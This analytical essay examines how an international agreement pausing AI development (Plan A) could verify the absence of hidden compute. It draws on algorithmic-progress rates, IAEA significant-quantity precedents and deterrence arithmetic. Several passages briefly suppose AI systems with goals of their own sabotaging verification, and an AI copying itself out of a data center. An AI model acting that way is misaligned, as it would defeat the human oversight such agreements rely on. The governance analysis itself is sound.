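Governments could lower the compute threshold as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), want regulators to have the power to revise thresholds quickly, based on tests of what models can do. Lowering the threshold would keep the ban aimed at the same capability, but it would make absence harder to certify. If methods improved 3-fold a year, a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁴ in about six years, and a state could exceed the lower threshold with far too few chips for satellites to find.

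A second approach is to slow the improvement. If restrictions on research cut a 3-fold yearly gain to 1.7-fold, the compute needed would take 4.2 years to fall from 100,000 H100e to 10,000, twice as long as at the 3-fold rate. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence or endangers verification. They argue that governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

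Verifiers could not rely on chip monitoring to catch that research, because some important advances took very little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that developing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 could do that in about 28 hours at the speed assumed earlier. FlashAttention, a widely used way to make transformers run faster, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 18 days on one H100. But developing ZeRO, a method for training large models across many chips, required a machine as fast as roughly 50 H100s, even though it took a negligible number of FLOP.

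Certifying that a state has no secret research program is also hard, since a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may keep them out of its classified laboratories too. Barnett adds that restrictions on human researchers would matter far less once AI systems could do the research. Scher and Thiergart expect that such systems could outpace verification, perhaps even by finding ways to make chips outside the monitored supply chain. They think AI could also strengthen verification, though a system with goals of its own might sabotage it.

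Chips eventually fail, which helps the verifier. If AI chips last at most six years, those smuggled into China by the end of 2025 will have stopped working by the end of 2031. As long as no new chips leak, the gap in the opening inventory would eventually close without anyone finding the missing chips.

Until then, better algorithms can more than make up for the failures. If a fifth of a hidden stock failed each year while algorithms became 3 times as efficient, the stock's effective size would still grow 2.4-fold a year. A stock of 10,000 H100e would match 100,000 H100e running today's algorithms after about 2.6 years, compared with 2.1 years if no chips failed. The state could also keep its chips switched off until it needed them, which would presumably make them last longer.

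Better monitoring would also give a verifier more time. Lowering the detection floor from 10,000 H100e to 1,000 would add 2.1 years if the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, but only 7 months if it fell by a factor of 60.

In Gan's main example, a pause is worth keeping for 18.9 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from cooperating. If both countries also did verified safety research, the pause would be worth keeping for 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start. Gan assigned the payoffs behind these figures without evidence, so the comparisons are more useful than the figures themselves.

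### How long Plan A expects to have

The pause in Plan A lasts about five years, longer than any of these examples. The scenario delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. It depends on finishing before verification fails, and Astral Codex Ten explains the deadlines.

A country would need a decade or more to gain a decisive advantage from the 1.5% of chips that verifiers might miss, which sets one limit on how long a finding of absence remains useful. Better chips and algorithms set another. Scott Alexander writes that once researchers can train a dangerous AI on university-scale hardware, agreements between rivals who don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He expects this within "a few decades", but thinks an agreement might collapse for political reasons first, noting that the 2015 nuclear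 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

A few decades is much longer than the table above allows. If the compute needed took 20 years to fall from 100,000 H100e to 16, it would fall only about 1.5-fold a year, half the slowest rate that Barnett cites. Plan A therefore has to slow algorithmic progress considerably, and several critics doubt that it would.

One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, thinks researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would require companies to make their research ideas public, but the critic would share them only with researchers who have security clearances. The project replied that the plan includes significant measures to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

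Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not protect the agreement if Chinese officials worked in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones, because both governments would learn of a very efficient algorithm and each could run it without the other knowing. A third thought algorithms were less of a threat, claiming without a source that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, hidden programs would fall behind because they would have too few chips for experiments.

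Some people who like much of Plan A would instead restrict the supply of chips, which would slow algorithmic progress. One supporter guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. It would also address a concern Tom Davidson raised, which *Additional research for Plan A* describes as "dry tinder". Plan A lets the declared stock of chips grow enormously while forbidding certain uses of it. If the agreement broke down, governments could quickly turn those chips to the forbidden work, even if every certificate had been right and nobody had hidden any chips.

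## How much hidden compute would matter

A government needs to know that its rival has too few undeclared chips to overtake everyone else or build something dangerous, but it doesn't need proof that the rival has none. If negotiators could agree on how many chips would be enough to do either, the verifier could aim to rule out that number and ignore any smaller number. The IAEA has planned its inspections this way since the late 1970s.

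### How the IAEA chose an amount

The standard safeguards agreement of 1972 commits the IAEA to the "timely detection" of any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but defines neither term. Technical advisers proposed figures in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figures allow for material lost in making the bomb.

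Each amount has a deadline, which depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb parts if everything else were ready.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium | 1 month |
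| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA can use longer deadlines in states that have the broader conclusion. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* reports that the goals had not changed in fifteen years, although the IAEA no longer applied them everywhere.

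Critics think the amounts are too large. Cochran's organization, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed cutting the amounts for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. It estimated that a highly skilled state could make a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium, and that even a state with little skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb with 6 kg. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, according to Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025).

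Moore suggests that the IAEA keeps the higher figure because halving the amount for plutonium would require it to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Negotiators choosing an amount for AI chips would face the same pressure to pick one that inspectors could afford to check.

Cochran also criticizes the deadlines. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in less than a month, and diplomats would need far longer than that to stop it. He doubts that a month would even be enough for the IAEA's staff to report to the board and the board to report to the UN Security Council.

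Inspectors can't always meet the goals either. Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel can't account for about 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium they process. A large plant might process 800 tonnes of fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium, so 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities, could be unaccounted for each year without any theft.

An equivalent for AI would also need an amount and a deadline. At the speed assumed earlier, 80,000 H100e would take a year to do 10²⁷ FLOP, while 500,000 would take about 58 days. The more chips a state has hidden, the less time inspectors have to find them. The amount would depend on the state's skill, as it does for bombs.

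Eight kilograms of plutonium can make a bomb however many bombs other countries have. People disagree about whether hidden compute is like that.

### Hidden compute as a share of the world's

In Plan A's scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100e and the world has about 200 million, so the project has 0.25% of the total. The number of hidden chips is plausible, since it is below Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers took into China. About half of the world's compute in the scenario goes to AI research, so even if the hidden project used all its chips for research, it would have only about 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else.

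The world total slightly overstates the gap because no single project uses all of it. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project with 27 million H100e. The hidden project would have less than 2% of that.

On this view, hidden compute matters only if it could help a state catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks a project this small would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

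The argument assumes that compute, not clever methods, determines who is ahead. A hidden project can copy published methods but not chips. Plan A is therefore designed to get most of its progress from larger training runs and to slow the search for better algorithms. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that this would make an easy algorithmic breakthrough matter more. If the open projects had agreed not to look for it, a hidden project might find it first.

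Under Plan A, the United States and China would also stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts, according to Astral Codex Ten. Their open projects would still have far more chips than a hidden project, but would no longer use them to train more capable models. A hidden project would not have to obey that limit, so it could keep improving its AI.

### Hidden compute as a fixed amount

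Other people worry about what a given number of chips can do, regardless of how much compute everyone else has. If it takes 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second to run an AI that works as well as a human researcher, 500,000 H100e could run about 200,000 of them at once. The rest of the world could run 80 million, but 200,000 AIs working around the clock might be enough to design a biological weapon or build an AI that nobody could control.

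The open world's larger supply of AI would help only if people could use it to defend against what the hidden project made. Such a defense is more likely to work against cyberattacks, where defenders can fix software, than against a new disease.

A hidden project would need less compute to be dangerous if it could obtain a trained model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers with connections so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out, and with guards who search people for USB drives. Thieves trying to steal a model would face the same obstacles.

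These precautions would not stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Mahmood describes a February 2026 memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of copying American models this way. Under Plan A, the whole world could use the new models, so a hidden project could query them too. The scenario's partial answer is that models released to the public "should be bad at AI research". A copy would then be less useful for making better AI, though it might still help in making weapons.

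### The same chips under two agreements

Suppose a state hides 500,000 H100e on the day an agreement begins, when the world has 200 million. The largest open training run uses a tenth of the world's chips for three months, and the hidden project uses all its chips for a year. The open run gets ten times as much compute as the hidden one.

One agreement lets monitored compute grow. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year until December 2027, and this example assumes that growth continues. The other agreement freezes training, so nobody may openly train a model larger than the largest that existed at the start. In both cases the hidden project learns each improvement in training methods and never gains or loses a chip.

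The table shows how a year-long hidden run would compare with the largest open run, after allowing for better methods.

| Years after the agreement begins | Monitored compute grows | Frozen, methods improve 3-fold a year | Frozen, methods improve 1.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 90% | 29% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 810% | 84% |

If monitored compute grows, the open projects also use the better methods, so only the number of chips matters and the hidden project soon becomes insignificant. Under a freeze, the best open model stays the same while the hidden project improves. If methods improve 3-fold a year, the hidden project passes that model in the third year. Slowing research so that methods improve only 1.7-fold a year delays this to the fifth year.

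The freeze in this example is less strict than the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, which 500,000 H100e could break in about an hour and a half. But existing models would stay in use, so a hidden project would have to do much more than break the ban to overtake them.

Hidden compute might do less harm in a frozen world for another reason. If a state secretly trained a very capable AI in Plan A's world, it could try to seize some of the vast supply of chips and robots that others had built. In a world without them, it would have to build its own factories, which satellites could see.

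### How precise the verifier would have to be

If monitored compute grows, the verifier can express its limit on hidden compute as a share of the world's chips. Governments willing to tolerate a hidden run up to a tenth the size of the largest open one could then accept 500,000 hidden H100e at the start and nearly 13 million four years later.

The agreement would be riskiest at the start. Plan A's verifiers might miss 1.5% of chips, or 3 million H100e. Running for a year, those chips would do 60% as much computing as the largest open run at the start, but only 12% as much as the largest open run two years later. A government that accepted the agreement would therefore be relying on the open projects to keep growing.

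A freeze would require much more precision. To stop a hidden project from matching the best open model with a year-long run begun five years after the freeze, verifiers would have to rule out these amounts:

- about 350,000 H100e if methods improve 1.7-fold a year
- about 20,000 if they improve 3-fold
- about 640 if they improve 6-fold

Twenty thousand H100e is 0.01% of a world stock of 200 million, so verifiers would have to account for 99.99% of the world's chips. A 0.1% error in production records could hide 200,000. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would be even harder to enforce, because 80 H100e could break it in a year, and that is one chip in 2.5 million.

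How an agreement defines its threshold can therefore determine whether anyone can verify compliance. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites the EU AI Act, which puts extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that stays fixed as open training runs grow. A treaty could instead set its threshold at a fraction of the largest open run, which would let inspectors ignore more hidden chips each year. Governments that worry about a particular weapon could not accept this, because the compute needed to develop the weapon would not rise with the threshold.

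### When cheating is not worth the risk

A verifier might not have to rule out a dangerous amount of hidden compute if the risk of detection were enough to deter anyone from hiding it. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement of 1972 lists both detection of diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection" as aims.

Plan A depends on deterrence too. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog quotes Plan A's claim that a hidden project would have less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and progressing fast enough, so the risk "would not be worth taking in the first place". That conclusion depends on how bad the consequences of failure would be.

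Suppose success is worth 10 units to the cheating state. It has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 30% chance of being caught, and a 60% chance that nothing happens because its project is too slow. Its expected gain from success is one unit, so cheating is worthwhile unless the punishment for being caught exceeds about 3.3 units. If the state thinks its rival has only a 50% chance of responding to a violation it detects, the punishment has to exceed about 6.7 units.

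The calculation also depends on the type of agreement. Under a freeze, the same hidden chips might have a 50% chance of success, which raises the expected gain to five units. With the same 30% chance of being caught, the punishment would have to be a loss of nearly 17 units to offset that gain.

An agreement that slowed the United States could leave China ahead whatever happened to its hidden project. But China would get the same benefit by complying, so this is a reason to sign the agreement, not to cheat on it. Cheating is harder to deter if the only punishment is that the agreement ends, because the cheating state would already have had a slower rival for months or years. Other governments would then have to threaten something worse.

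Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and escalate to disrupting the forbidden project. Plan A relies on a harsher threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could destroy the other's monitored chips, and the other could do the same in return.

A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario doubts that anyone would believe this threat. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar shows clearly when a rival has launched its missiles, whereas warnings about AI would come from experts who often disagree. The critic also fears that a government would use the threat for unrelated reasons, for example if its economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's. And the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes before the destruction begins. The project replied that openness about research combined with this threat would still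 be a big improvement on having no agreement, and invited the critic to propose a better structure.

Hidden compute would be an especially poor trigger for such a threat. Inspectors would usually find a gap in the chip records or an unexplained power bill well before they found the chips. A president who heard there was a 60% chance of a hidden data center would probably not sacrifice his own country's data centers over it, and the cheating state would know that.

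A milder response could therefore deter better. Suppose that, in the first example, inspectors had a 30% chance of finding strong grounds for suspicion but only a 5% chance of finding proof. If other governments would act only on proof, the punishment would have to exceed 20 units to deter cheating. If they would impose sanctions on strong suspicion, sanctions of four units would be enough, but innocent states would sometimes face them too.
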